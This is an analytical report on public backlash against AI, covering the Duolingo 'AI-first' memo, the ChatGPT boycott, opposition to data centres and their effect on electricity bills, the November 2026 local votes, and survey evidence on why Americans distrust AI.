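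## Companies that faced a backlash over AI, and what it cost them

The companies in the two best-measured disputes over AI both kept growing. Duolingo, a language-learning app, gained users more slowly after customers protested against its plans for AI. OpenAI lost market share around the time of a boycott of ChatGPT. Other factors contributed in both cases. Far more people say in surveys that they punish brands for using AI than these losses suggest.

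### Duolingo's "AI-first" memo

In April 2025 Luis von Ahn, Duolingo's co-founder and chief executive, posted a staff memo on LinkedIn saying the company would become "AI-first". According to CX Dive (2025), a trade publication, Duolingo would stop using contractors for work that AI could handle, and teams could hire only if they couldn't automate more of their work. Von Ahn was willing to accept "occasional small hits on quality" in return for speed.

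Customers announced on social media that they would boycott Duolingo. The protest was especially strong on TikTok, and the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) found it hard to tell whether it threatened the business or came from a loud minority. Within weeks von Ahn posted a second memo saying that AI would not replace employees and that hiring was continuing at the same speed. In August he admitted to The New York Times that he "did not give enough context" the first time, and said that Duolingo had never laid off a full-time employee (Fortune, 2025). He changed the explanation more than the policy, since the company still expected staff to get more done with AI and still expected its use of contractors to vary with its needs.

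Duolingo's case is easier to follow than most because the company publishes its number of daily users every quarter. Its *Shareholder letter Q2 2025* (2025) covers the quarter when the protest began, and Duolingo (2025) announced the next quarter's results in November. The 2026 figures come from Pulse 2.0's *Duolingo* (2026) and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026).

| Quarter | Daily users (millions) | Growth in daily users over a year (%) | Growth in revenue over a year (%) |
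| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April–June 2025 | 47.7 | 40 | 41 |
| July–September 2025 | more than 50 | 36 | 41 |
| April–June 2026 | 58.7 | 23 | 18 |
| July–September 2026 | 64.9 | 29 | 14 |

Von Ahn acknowledged to investors in August 2025 that the memo had slowed Duolingo's user growth. Nobody outside the company can say by how much. Each percentage point of annual growth was then equal to about 340,000 daily users, so if the memo reduced growth by five points, Duolingo had about 1.7 million fewer daily users, or 3% to 4% fewer, than it would otherwise have had. The company still raised its forecast for the year's bookings (the value of what customers buy).

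Duolingo's user growth had been 59% a year before the protest, and some slowdown was likely whatever von Ahn wrote. Growth kept slowing, to below 23% by early 2026. If the protest had been the main cause, we would expect growth to pick up as people forgot about it. In February 2026 von Ahn acknowledged the slowdown and chose to improve the free version of the app at the expense of short-term revenue (PYMNTS's *Duolingo Bets on User Growth to Outpace AI Disruption* (2026)). This suggests he thought the free version was part of the problem.

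User growth then recovered without Duolingo giving up AI. According to *What Duolingo (DUOL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Sanders, 2026), von Ahn credited mainly the hundreds of product experiments that the company runs each week, along with promotions with two computer games and a campaign that let people revive lapsed streaks of daily lessons. Duolingo also moved its AI video calls from its most expensive subscription to a cheaper one with about ten times as many users, which it could do because the cost of a call had dropped from about 30 cents to well under one cent.

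The Next Web (2026) reported that Duolingo's shares were about 80% below their peak after the company forecast that bookings would grow only 10% to 12% in 2026. The forecast reflected the company's decision to put users ahead of revenue. Investors may also have feared that chatbots would replace language apps, and any fall caused by that fear would not be a result of the backlash.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

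On 28 February 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Its rival Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had declined a partnership with the department. The contract was worth up to $200 million, according to *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The people who objected were chatbot users, and many switched to another chatbot.

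*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives early estimates from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use. On the day the deal was announced, US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% and one-star reviews rose 775%. Claude, which had ranked 124th in Apple's US App Store a month earlier, reached first place.

A 295% rise means that almost four times as many people deleted the app as on the day before, which is hard to interpret without the starting number. If one user in 1,000 normally deletes it each day, four in 1,000 did so that Saturday. The number of people using the app is a better guide. ChatGPT's daily US users dropped 13% on the Saturday, but Lee put the fall from the previous week at only 2%. App store rankings can also mislead, because they reflect recent downloads more than the number of users. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times the size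 of Claude's.

The protest lasted longer than a weekend. Huang (2026), in *State of AI 2026*, also using Sensor Tower's data, found that US uninstalls of ChatGPT peaked in the week of 9 to 15 March at about three times their usual level. They later fell towards the average, according to TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* (2026). Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT only from 1 to 5 March, but the gap between them afterwards was much smaller than it had been before.

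OpenAI's business as a whole kept growing. In May ChatGPT became the fastest mobile app to reach a billion monthly users. Its weekly users grew from 900 million in February to more than 1.2 billion by December, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report that cites Bloomberg, and paying subscriptions grew faster. These are worldwide totals, so they could hide a loss of American users.

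OpenAI's market share did fall, but the decline was under way well before the Pentagon deal. Nolan (2026) reported it in early February in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*. *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), by the tracking firm Apptopia, found that ChatGPT's share of daily US users among the top seven chatbot apps fell from 57% to 42% between August 2025 and February 2026, while Gemini's rose from about 13% to 25%. By Sensor Tower's count of people using each chatbot by app or website, ChatGPT's worldwide share went below 50% for the first time in March and was 46.4% in May, when Google's Gemini had 27.7% and Claude 10.3%. Gemini's advantage is that Google builds it into Android phones and search.

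The boycott probably helped Claude more than it hurt ChatGPT. Claude's US market share rose from 4.4% to nearly 14% in the year to May 2026, though some of that growth had other causes. Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements raised Claude's daily users by 11%, according to EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*, and the share of users who stopped using Claude also fell. Anthropic had also just made it easier to import saved information from other chatbots.

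Few people had made Claude their main chatbot by the summer. For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American AI users through Prolific in June. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%, although 34% had used Claude in the past month. Among the 592 people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trust, 59% ranked Claude higher.

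This boycott was easy to join because people could replace ChatGPT with a similar product in a few minutes, for free. Refusing AI altogether can be much harder. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* describes a 20-year-old student in North Carolina who felt she had to learn to use AI, against her own ethics, to stay competitive in the job market. The ease of switching may explain why a dispute about a military contract measurably changed behaviour, while general dislike of AI rarely does.

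### Customer service bots and personalised prices

Some anger at AI is about poor treatment, and people might object just as much to a recorded phone menu or an unhelpful employee. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had boasted about its customer service chatbot and said it had not hired anyone for a year. In the spring of 2025 its chief executive announced that the company would hire people again because of the chatbot's "lower quality" (Fortune (2025)). The decision, which no boycott forced, is good evidence that management thought it had automated too much, but weak evidence of how many customers minded.

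Survey evidence on these chatbots is less negative than the headlines. In a survey of 1,011 American adults by the software firm Sogolytics, 22% said AI made customer service worse and 19% said it made it better. The margin of error on that three-point difference is about four points even for a random sample, and 59% of respondents chose neither answer. Retail Customer Experience's *As retailers automate CX trust deficit grows* (2026) nevertheless presents the result as a sign of deep scepticism. In the same survey, 43% were willing to use AI tools if they made service faster, while 39% worried about accuracy, 37% worried about losing empathy and human contact, and 35% struggled when AI couldn't handle a complex problem. A company could address several of these problems by letting customers reach a person easily.

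Zou found that privacy concerns were also less about AI than about people reading users' conversations. Participants chose between hypothetical subscriptions that differed in price and in how the company treated their conversations. They valued keeping human reviewers out at $11.20 a month, more than keeping the conversations out of AI training or avoiding sponsored answers. They spent no real money, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar figure.

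Pricing algorithms have also drawn a backlash. MediaPost's commentary *Booed Off Stage* (2026) describes consumers across industries "revolting" against algorithms that treat them "like wallets to be optimized in real time". Dynamic pricing is easily confused with personalised pricing. With dynamic pricing, a price changes over time but is the same for everyone at any given moment, as when an airline raises fares while seats sell out. Personalised pricing uses data about individuals to charge them different prices at the same moment.

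Since November 2025, New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act has required most businesses that personalise prices to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The law does not ban the practice, and a shopper who reads the notice doesn't learn whether other people are paying more or less. The notice is a kind of AI label, but one that shows people how a company is treating them. If retailers published sales from before and after they added it, researchers could see whether people buy less when they have reason to think a price is unfair. Even then, a fall in sales would not show that shoppers dislike algorithms, since they might react the same way to a shopkeeper who looked them over and named a price.

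### How companies have adapted

Companies have responded to complaints in very different ways. Mozilla gave Firefox users a way to turn AI off, and Meta quickly stopped Muse Image from using public Instagram photos. Both changes cost the companies little, and Mozilla could keep offering AI to the great majority of users, who left it on.

McDonald's in the Netherlands withdrew an AI-made Christmas advertisement in December 2025, days after releasing it, because viewers disliked it so much. Coca-Cola faced similar criticism over its AI-made Christmas advertisements in 2024 but made new ones in 2025. Neither decision measures lost sales, and the effect of a single advertisement would be very hard to detect because Christmas sales of burgers and soft drinks also depend on prices, weather and many other advertisements.

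Some brands advertise that they avoid AI. The soap brand Dove promised in 2024 never to use AI-generated images in place of real women, and the American clothing brand Aerie made a similar pledge in October 2025. Such promises are easy to make for companies that already used real models, and they suit products whose customers care about honest pictures of bodies. They are weaker evidence of whether a "human-made" label would sell software or furniture.

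The evidence that AI labels can put buyers off gives companies a reason to stop using the word "AI", but there is little sign that companies in general are doing so. Huang counted more than 200,000 apps that mentioned AI in their descriptions in 2026, and estimated that companies worldwide spent more than $1.3 billion on advertisements mentioning it in the first three months of the year. These totals would not show whether some companies had dropped the word from products such as coffee makers while software firms added it to theirs.

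AI companies have hardly softened their message. Axios reported in spring 2026 that Dario Amodei had again warned of a "serious employment crisis", and that Sam Altman had called this "fear-based marketing". Paul Argenti, a Dartmouth professor who studies corporate reputation, told Axios that Google and Microsoft communicate better than the newer AI companies. Amodei may believe his warning, in which case more reassuring advertising would be worse for the public, even if it helped his company.

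### Surveys of people who say they punish brands

In June 2026 the market research company SegmentOS announced that 36% of 1,017 American adults had cancelled, switched to a competitor, left a bad review, unsubscribed or otherwise acted against a brand in the previous six months because it felt too driven by AI. SegmentOS's *New Study* calls this an "AI Tax".

The figure is probably too high, but even if it is accurate, it could mean little for any one company, because the survey counted anyone who had acted against at least one brand. If each person dealt with 50 brands and 36% of people each left one of them, the average brand would lose about 0.7% of its customers in six months, too few for most companies to notice among the people who leave for other reasons. Some of the actions also cost companies nothing. Someone who unsubscribes from a shop's emails, for example, may still buy there.

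These surveys also rely on people remembering what they did and why. A customer who left because of high prices and a bad chatbot may name the chatbot when a survey is about AI. Respondents may also be wrong about whether a brand used AI, since even the judges in the Taboola study sometimes mistook human-made images for AI. SegmentOS found that 59% of people aged 18 to 28 reported punishing a brand, compared with 18% of those 61 and over. Young adults have become more worried about AI, so some gap is believable, but they also give the least reliable answers in opt-in surveys.

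Sixty-eight percent of respondents said they would choose a human-made product over an otherwise identical AI-made one at the same price. Because the prices were equal, that preference could be very slight. Among people earning $120,000 or more, 68% said they would pay extra for human-made products, which is a stronger stated preference. But the AI label made no measurable difference in Conlon and Schwardmann's games market, where people paid real money.

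SegmentOS argues that brands rarely see the damage because customers seldom explain why they left. It may be right, and case studies miss this point. Complaints on TikTok are easy to count, but when a thousand people quietly let a subscription lapse, the company's accounts don't show whether they objected to AI or just lost interest.

### Why well-known cases are a poor guide

The famous cases are not typical, because journalists write about disputes that are already prominent. Duolingo was especially likely to become one because its social media accounts were drawing more than a billion unpaid views a quarter by 2026, and its critics could use the same platforms. Many companies announced similar plans and attracted much less attention. One was the e-commerce company Shopify, which faced criticism over a memo suggesting that gains from AI would take the place of new hires.

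Choosing highly publicized cases could mislead in either direction. Companies that attract big protests may lose more customers than most, which would make AI look riskier for business than it is. They also tend to be large and popular, and to be growing fast enough to hide a loss that would seriously damage a small company.

A better method would be to compare each company with similar companies that faced no protest. If, for example, Duolingo's user growth had slowed by nine percentage points after April 2025 and growth at comparable apps had slowed by six, the estimated effect of the protest would be three points. This estimate would still be uncertain, because no other app is much like Duolingo and something else could have affected Duolingo alone in the same months.

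Companies could get much better evidence by giving an AI feature to a random half of their customers and comparing how many cancel. Duolingo ran a similar test on whether to offer its video calls in the cheaper subscription, and found that doing so was good for revenue. Because the test compared two ways of selling an AI feature, it doesn't show how many customers would have preferred an app without the feature.

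## Opposition to data centres, rising household costs, and protest

Opposition to data centres is the clearest case of unease about AI turning into organised action. Most Americans oppose having one built near them, and in November 2026 supporters of restrictions won 46 of 47 local votes. Electricity bills are a leading complaint, but how much data centres raise them varies by region and year. Dislike of AI explains only part of the opposition.

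### How many Americans are opposed

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of people surveyed in March 2026 opposed "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence", including 48% who were strongly opposed. In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has never gone above 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

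Other polls give lower figures, mostly because they let people stay neutral:

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Oppose (%) | Support (%) | Neither or no answer (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup (2026) | 2–18 March | 71 | 27 | 3 |
| Annenberg, first survey | February–March | 49 | 21 | 30 |
| Annenberg, second survey | 16 June–19 July | 61 | 14 | 25 |
| Public First and ITIF | 8–12 August | 46 | 26 | 28 |

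Gallup's question also mentions AI, which may have put some people off. The two Annenberg surveys are the best evidence of a trend because they used the same question. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that the 12-point rise was the largest change on any AI question the center asked. The Public First figure comes from an opt-in survey and doesn't show that opposition fell again in August. TechRadar (2026) reports that 75% of registered voters in a Heatmap Pro poll that month were opposed, and that strong support had dropped from 13% to 4% in a year.

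People are more likely to oppose data centres closer to home. In October, ABC News reported that about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centres in the country and that a larger share opposed them in their own communities. Stockton University found a larger difference in New Jersey, where voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in the state and 65% in their own town.

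Few opponents of data centres have lived near one. Only 8% of Americans do, and Pew found that living near one made little difference to people's views, according to Fortune (2026). In Loudoun County, Virginia, revenue from data centres has helped cut property taxes by 30% over a decade, yet 51% of voters there thought data centres made their tax bills worse, according to Development Docket (2026). Voters compare this year's bill with last year's, and can't see what they would have paid without the data centres.

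### How a data centre affects other people's electricity bills

A data centre can raise or lower its neighbours' electricity bills. Much of a utility's spending goes on poles, wires and power plants, which cost about the same however much electricity people use. A large new customer helps pay for them, which lowers the average price. But if the utility has to build expensive new plants and lines for that customer, the average price can rise.

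Suppose a utility sells 100 units of electricity at 15 cents each, which just covers its costs, and a data centre wants another 10.

- If the extra units cost 10 cents each to supply and everyone pays the same price, the price falls to about 14.5 cents.
- If they cost 20 cents each, the price rises to about 15.5 cents.
- If they cost 20 cents each but the data centre has negotiated a price of 12 cents, the other customers make up the difference and pay 15.8 cents.

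Consumer advocates worry most about the last case. Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara (2026), in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, review a report arguing that many data centres have confidential contracts at a discount, and that utilities class the lines and plants built for them as general improvements so that all customers pay. They also cite an estimate that customers in seven states paid $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission projects that connected data centres. (Google's charitable arm helped fund the review, which does not seem to have softened it.)

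Data centres can also raise household bills through wholesale markets, where power plants sell electricity to utilities. Grid operators use the cheapest plants first, and the most expensive plant they need sets the price for all, so extra demand can raise the price of every unit. Some operators also run capacity auctions, which pay plants for promising to be available in future. In PJM, the grid that covers 13 states including Virginia and Ohio, the auction price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024 to $329 for 2026. The auctions use forecast demand, so part of the increase passed on to customers came from data centres that had not yet been built.

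### What the studies find

The most reassuring study, *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026), estimates that data centres lowered household electricity prices by about 6% between 2019 and 2024. Comparing states directly would be misleading, because companies may choose places where they expect power to stay cheap. The study therefore predicts each state's data centre growth from the length of its highways in the 1947 interstate plan, because the planners weren't responding to today's electricity prices.

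That works only if the highway plan has no other connection to recent electricity prices, which is hard to be sure of. The plan also predicts data centre growth fairly weakly, though the researchers used a test designed for weak predictors. They warn that supply shortages could reverse their result. Their data end just before 2025, when household electricity prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation after roughly tracking it for five years.

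Economists at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, whose data run to 2025, found that data centres caused a small increase in power prices. Nordqvist (2026), in *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*, puts the increase at $1.70 per megawatt-hour for households and $5.40 for industry. An MIT working paper estimates that data centres raised household prices by 2.1%, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026).

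The effect in PJM is much larger. Its independent market monitor calculated that existing and forecast data centres accounted for $10.48 per megawatt-hour of the wholesale price in the first seven months of 2026, or 9% of the total (Utility Dive, 2026). That figure covers only the capacity auctions. The monitor told Utility Dive that data centres were responsible for 38% of the charges in the July auction.

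Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled what would happen in Texas if all 371 announced data centre projects were built by 2030. In their main case, household electricity prices rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in the summer season, with about two-thirds of the increase coming through the wholesale market. The rise was 0.92 cents if companies could build gas plants beside the data centres. Many announced projects will never be built, but even with only a quarter of the planned demand, the wholesale part of the increase was still 60% as large.

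The table converts these estimates into monthly costs for a home that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month, close to the American average. Where an estimate is a percentage, the conversion uses the July 2026 price of 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Estimate | Place and period | Change in monthly bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watten and colleagues | United States, 2019–2024 | about −$10 |
| Harvard and Pennsylvania economists | Utilities studied, 2020–2025 | about +$1.50 |
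| MIT working paper | United States | about +$3.40 |
| PJM market monitor | PJM, January–July 2026 | up to about +$9.40 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Texas, summer 2030 (forecast) | about +$15 |

The PJM figure assumes that suppliers pass on the whole cost. The estimates use different methods and can't all be compared directly, but they are consistent with the view that data centres helped pay for the grid while it had spare capacity, and have begun to raise other customers' costs where capacity has run short. The New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill? Mostly Not. Yet.* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion.

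Averages also do not show who pays. A Cornell study, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026), estimated that data centres paid 38% of the $8.25 billion in grid costs linked to their growth in 2025, and that residents paid most of the rest. The burden was heaviest on poorer rural households, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026).

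The share of people who blame data centres for higher electricity prices rose from 28% in the summer of 2025 to 53% a year later, according to Heatmap Pro polls. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) cites these polls but argues that data centres are not to blame. The complaint is fair in PJM but so far too harsh for most of the country. In California, for example, wildfire costs add about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than 20 times the Harvard and Pennsylvania estimate for data centres.

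### Phones and computers

AI has also made phones and computers more expensive. AI companies are buying more of the supply of memory chips for their data centres, so device makers have to pay more for the rest, and they pass the cost on to customers whether or not those customers use AI. Unlike residents near a data centre, these customers cannot object through a local council.

### What opponents have stopped

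Opponents blocked or delayed at least 48 data centre projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to a Data Center Watch count reported by Development Docket, and the number of local opposition groups doubled to nearly 400. Heatmap Pro counted a record number of cancellations in the first quarter of 2026, and Axios said this was unsettling investors.

These totals exaggerate the damage to the industry because they count delayed projects that companies may still build along with cancelled ones, and because a developer turned away from one town can often go to another. Clark and Halsey (*AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, 2026) argue that old power grids and slow connections to them threaten the building boom far more than residents do. But they wrote in February, before most of the rise in opposition that Annenberg measured.

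Several states have since moved to pause large data centres. In April, Maine's legislature passed a measure to block until autumn 2027 any data centre that draws more than 20 megawatts, The Spokesman-Review reported. New York began a one-year moratorium on large data centres in July, and Texas also paused permits for them. A pause is less politically risky than a ban, and it gives regulators time to decide who should pay for new power lines.

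### The November 2026 elections

In February 2026 the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centres. Residents gathered enough signatures to force a vote, and about 80% voted to overturn the rezoning, although the developer's deal had reportedly fallen apart by then. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) tracked 47 local measures in ten states on election night, including four in Wilmington. Supporters of restrictions won all but one, typically with about 77% of the vote. CNBC counted 41 measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

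Opponents of data centres won all 13 measures in which they needed a "no" vote and 33 of the 34 in which they needed a "yes", so a habit of voting "no" to anything unfamiliar can't explain the results. The voters were not a cross-section of the country, however. Towns content with their data centres seldom vote on them, and the roughly 260,000 votes cast were well under 1% of the total in a midterm election.

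It is harder to tell whether data centres affected the races for Congress and governor. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But a late-October poll by the firm TrueDot.ai showed how much such answers depend on the way the question is asked. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% reported an influence. Only 3% of the whole sample named data centres as their most important issue.

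OpenAI, which needs data centres, paid for the TrueDot survey, but the comparison between two random halves of the sample is still sound. Even 33% is probably too high an estimate of the votes at stake, because people who already supported a candidate can count the candidate's stance on data centres as one more reason to do so.

Candidates who campaigned against data centres did well. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat by about five points after calling his opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio". In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt new approvals. But about nine in ten voters in NBC's poll called corruption and the cost of living crucial or major factors, so these two victories can't show how many votes the data centre message added. Lundry thinks data centres were the part of the affordability problem that people could see and vote against,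 which fits both the local landslides and the 3%.

### Boos and demonstrations

Most of the visible protest has been about data centres, with demonstrations in dozens of states by the summer of 2026. The best-known protest about AI itself came in May, when students at a graduation ceremony booed the property executive Gloria Caulfield for praising it. One crowd is a small sample, but the booing was consistent with polls, which found worry about AI and jobs rising fastest in the graduates' age group.

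Attacks on people or property have been rare. They get far more coverage than planning meetings, but one person's attack is not evidence of what millions of worried people think or would support. Opponents have mostly used petitions, hearings, lawsuits and ballots, and they have won often enough to have good reason to continue using them.

### Is it about AI, or about land and bills?

Opponents of data centres mostly give local reasons. In Gallup's open-ended question, half of opponents mentioned the use of resources, with 18% each naming water and energy. About a fifth mentioned quality of life and a similar share mentioned costs, while most of the remaining answers were about AI itself. In the TrueDot survey, 23% of voters said higher electricity bills were their biggest worry about data centres, and 15% said harm from AI.

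The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes a November 2025 survey in which Americans rated data centres and other facilities from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Data centres scored 0.51, below car factories (0.57) and warehouses (0.61) but well above petrochemical plants (0.37). The belief that a data centre would harm local quality of life predicted opposition nearly three times as well as any other belief measured, including one about electricity prices. This finding is partly circular, because people who dislike data centres for any reason are likely to say that one would make their area worse.

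By August 2026, data centres had ranked last of ten kinds of development in *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), a poll by Public First and ITIF, a think tank that wants more data centres built. Support exceeded opposition by 21 points for a warehouse and by two points for a power plant, but opposition exceeded support by 20 points for a data centre. Warehouses were still popular, so people had not turned against large buildings in general.

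The same poll gives a rough idea of how much AI contributes to the opposition. Supporters of building more data centres in America for online banking, video streaming and photo storage outnumbered opponents by 18 points, but opponents led by two points when the purpose was training AI models. The buildings would look much the same, so most of that 20-point difference must come from attitudes to AI. Net support for a data centre in people's own community, with no purpose given, was another 18 points lower. Location therefore seems to matter about as much as AI does.

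An experiment at the University of Virginia's National Security Institute suggests that people's views of AI affect their opposition to data centres. Researchers randomly assigned people to consider a data centre, a warehouse, a nuclear plant or a landfill. The institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people judged the other three on their merits but used the data centre to pass judgement on the AI industry.

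The Annenberg surveys suggest otherwise. Local opposition rose 12 points while the share of people who expected AI to harm the country did not rise, so worsening attitudes to AI probably did not cause the increase. Heavy users of AI were far more hopeful about it than light users or non-users, but about as likely to oppose a local data centre (60% of heavy users, 60% of light users and 64% of non-users). The two findings are compatible if people who already distrusted AI companies learned during 2026 that those companies wanted to build nearby and that residents could stop them.

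Distrust of government and technology companies probably contributes to the opposition too. In the TrueDot survey, 28% of voters said politicians not listening had affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the data centres themselves. The think tank Third Way found that people did not trust technology companies or the government to protect their interests. Some of the opposition is older than the AI boom. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) links the November results to a fight Black environmental organisers have waged for years.

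Changes in electricity pricing could show whether household bills are the main reason people oppose data centres. Oregon now requires utilities to charge data centres a different rate from other industries, and several other states are considering similar rules. If bills are the main objection, opposition should fall where residents can see that data centres cover their own electricity costs. The drop may be small, though. In the Public First poll, 49% of Americans preferred to leave a nearby plot with no other viable use empty, while 33% would have put a data centre on it.

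## Tests of what causes the unease

Fear for jobs and distrust of the people who control AI fit the evidence about American unease best, and lack of knowledge fits it worst. None of the usual explanations fits every group. A wave of warnings about human extinction in September 2026 hardly changed how Americans expected AI to affect their daily lives.

### What each explanation predicts

Polls can't isolate a cause, because pollsters can't randomly assign people to fear for their jobs. But each explanation implies which people should be most worried or when worry should have risen.

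| Explanation | Prediction |
| --- | --- |
| Fear for jobs | Worry about AI rises most where fear of job losses rises most |
| Distrust of companies and government | Worry rises where trust falls, and falls where trust recovers |
| Loss of skill, judgment and human contact | Worry is greatest among people who expect AI to do their thinking for them |
| Privacy and false information | People who already mistrust digital technology mistrust AI too |
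| Fear of catastrophe | Worry jumps after prominent warnings |
| News coverage and the industry's own warnings | Worry rises even among people who have never used AI |
| Lack of knowledge | The best-informed people worry least |

More than one explanation can be right. Under-30s are a poor group for telling the explanations apart, because they became more pessimistic about almost everything at once. In Gallup's surveys, their expectations of harm and of job losses jumped between 2025 and 2026, and the share with no trust at all in businesses' use of AI rose 12 points. Other groups are more useful because their answers moved in different directions.

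### Listed risks and fears in people's own words

In October 2026 Ipsos asked Americans how high the risk was that the growth of AI would lead to various harms. ABC News gives the percentages who called each risk high:

| Risk | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73 | majority | majority | majority |
| Loss of many jobs | 65 | majority | majority | majority |
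| People losing the ability to make their own decisions | 62 | 68 | 63 | 55 |
| More economic inequality | 54 | 66 | 57 | 36 |
| Human extinction | 33 | 40 | 34 | 24 |

This ranking shows how common each fear is, but not how much it contributes to people's overall opinion of AI. Someone could fear AI-assisted hackers and still be glad to have AI. Differences between groups are more informative. The parties differ most on inequality, by 30 points, which could help explain why Democrats are now the more worried party. Concern about inequality apparently doesn't depend on people's own finances, since similar majorities at every income level called the risk high.

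A list of worries also suggests answers to respondents. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026), which surveyed 1,741 voters in February 2026, avoided this by asking them to describe in their own words how AI would change things over the next five years. Roughly one in five of those who answered this question wrote about lost jobs or wealth going to the technology's owners, far more than mentioned any other theme. Misinformation came second and the decline of human skills third, while dozens mentioned water, electricity or data centres. Neither hacking nor extinction was among the main themes. Few people therefore seem to think of hacking unprompted, even though it tops the list when a pollster mentions it.

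In a much larger survey, Anthropic (2026) also found that job losses were the most common fear about AI, in every state. Nationally, 64% of Americans feared them, and 56% feared "cognitive dependency", or relying on AI to think for them. The Decoder reports that YouGov ran the survey online in late 2025 with 51,993 people aged 16 and over. Anthropic sells AI, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate these fears.

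### Jobs

The idea that fear of job losses causes unease about AI fits the polling of young adults well, but that of middle-aged people much less well. McClain and Park reported that young adults' concern about AI rose together with their expectation of job losses in Pew's polls. Gallup found that the share of people aged 45 to 59 expecting fewer jobs rose from 75% to 84% between 2025 and 2026, while concern among 50- to 64-year-olds fell five points in Pew's polls. The age groups and questions don't match exactly, but if job fears drove general unease, these two figures should not have moved in opposite directions.

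Jobs may come to mind first because more people now think AI can do the work. Since 2023, the share of Americans who think AI performs worse than people has dropped seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now think AI does about as well as a person. This higher opinion of AI's abilities has not made people like it more, which makes sense if they are thinking about who will be paid to do the work. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock.

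Heavy users of AI are about as likely as non-users to expect job losses, but they are far more hopeful about AI's effect on the country. Job fears can't explain that difference, so they are at most one part of people's overall opinion.

### Skill, judgment and human contact

Younger people are more likely to fear that AI will weaken people's minds. In the October Ipsos survey, 67% of people under 50 saw a high risk of losing the ability to make decisions without AI, which implies about 56% of older people did. In a Pew survey reported in TechSpot's *52% of Americans now more concerned than excited about AI*, 61% of young adults said AI could harm their ability to think creatively. Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, discussed these surveys in an interview with Wiblin, whose summary lists the loss of core human abilities as a main source of public fear.

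Few people report such damage in their own lives. More people say chatbots help their creativity than say chatbots hurt it. Pew Research Center found that 6% of adults reported a benefit to their relationships, 7% reported harm and 35% saw no effect. Most of the rest did not use chatbots.

People may be poor judges of their own decline, or they may fear more for others, especially children, than for themselves. They may also be wrong about the danger. Nobody seems to have asked the same question about skills every year, so it is impossible to tell whether this fear grew before or after young adults turned against AI.

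### Trust in companies and government

Distrust is widespread. In a September 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% trusted them a lot. Gallup found that 27% trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Most people in Pew's February survey also lacked confidence in the government. The table gives the percentages with little or no confidence in each:

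| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62 | 70 | 54 |
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67 | 61 | 74 |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59 | 60 | 59 |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59 | 53 | 65 |

In recent years, distrust and concern about AI have risen among Democrats and fallen among Republicans, as this explanation predicts. It also fits differences between countries, since countries where more people trust their government to regulate AI tend to be less worried.

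Party loyalty could explain both answers, though. Republicans probably gained confidence in the government largely because a Republican became president, and a Democrat who dislikes Donald Trump may dislike whatever he promotes. The figures for companies are a somewhat cleaner test, because the change of president didn't replace the firms' leaders. Those figures moved in the same directions as confidence in the government, but by only six or seven points.

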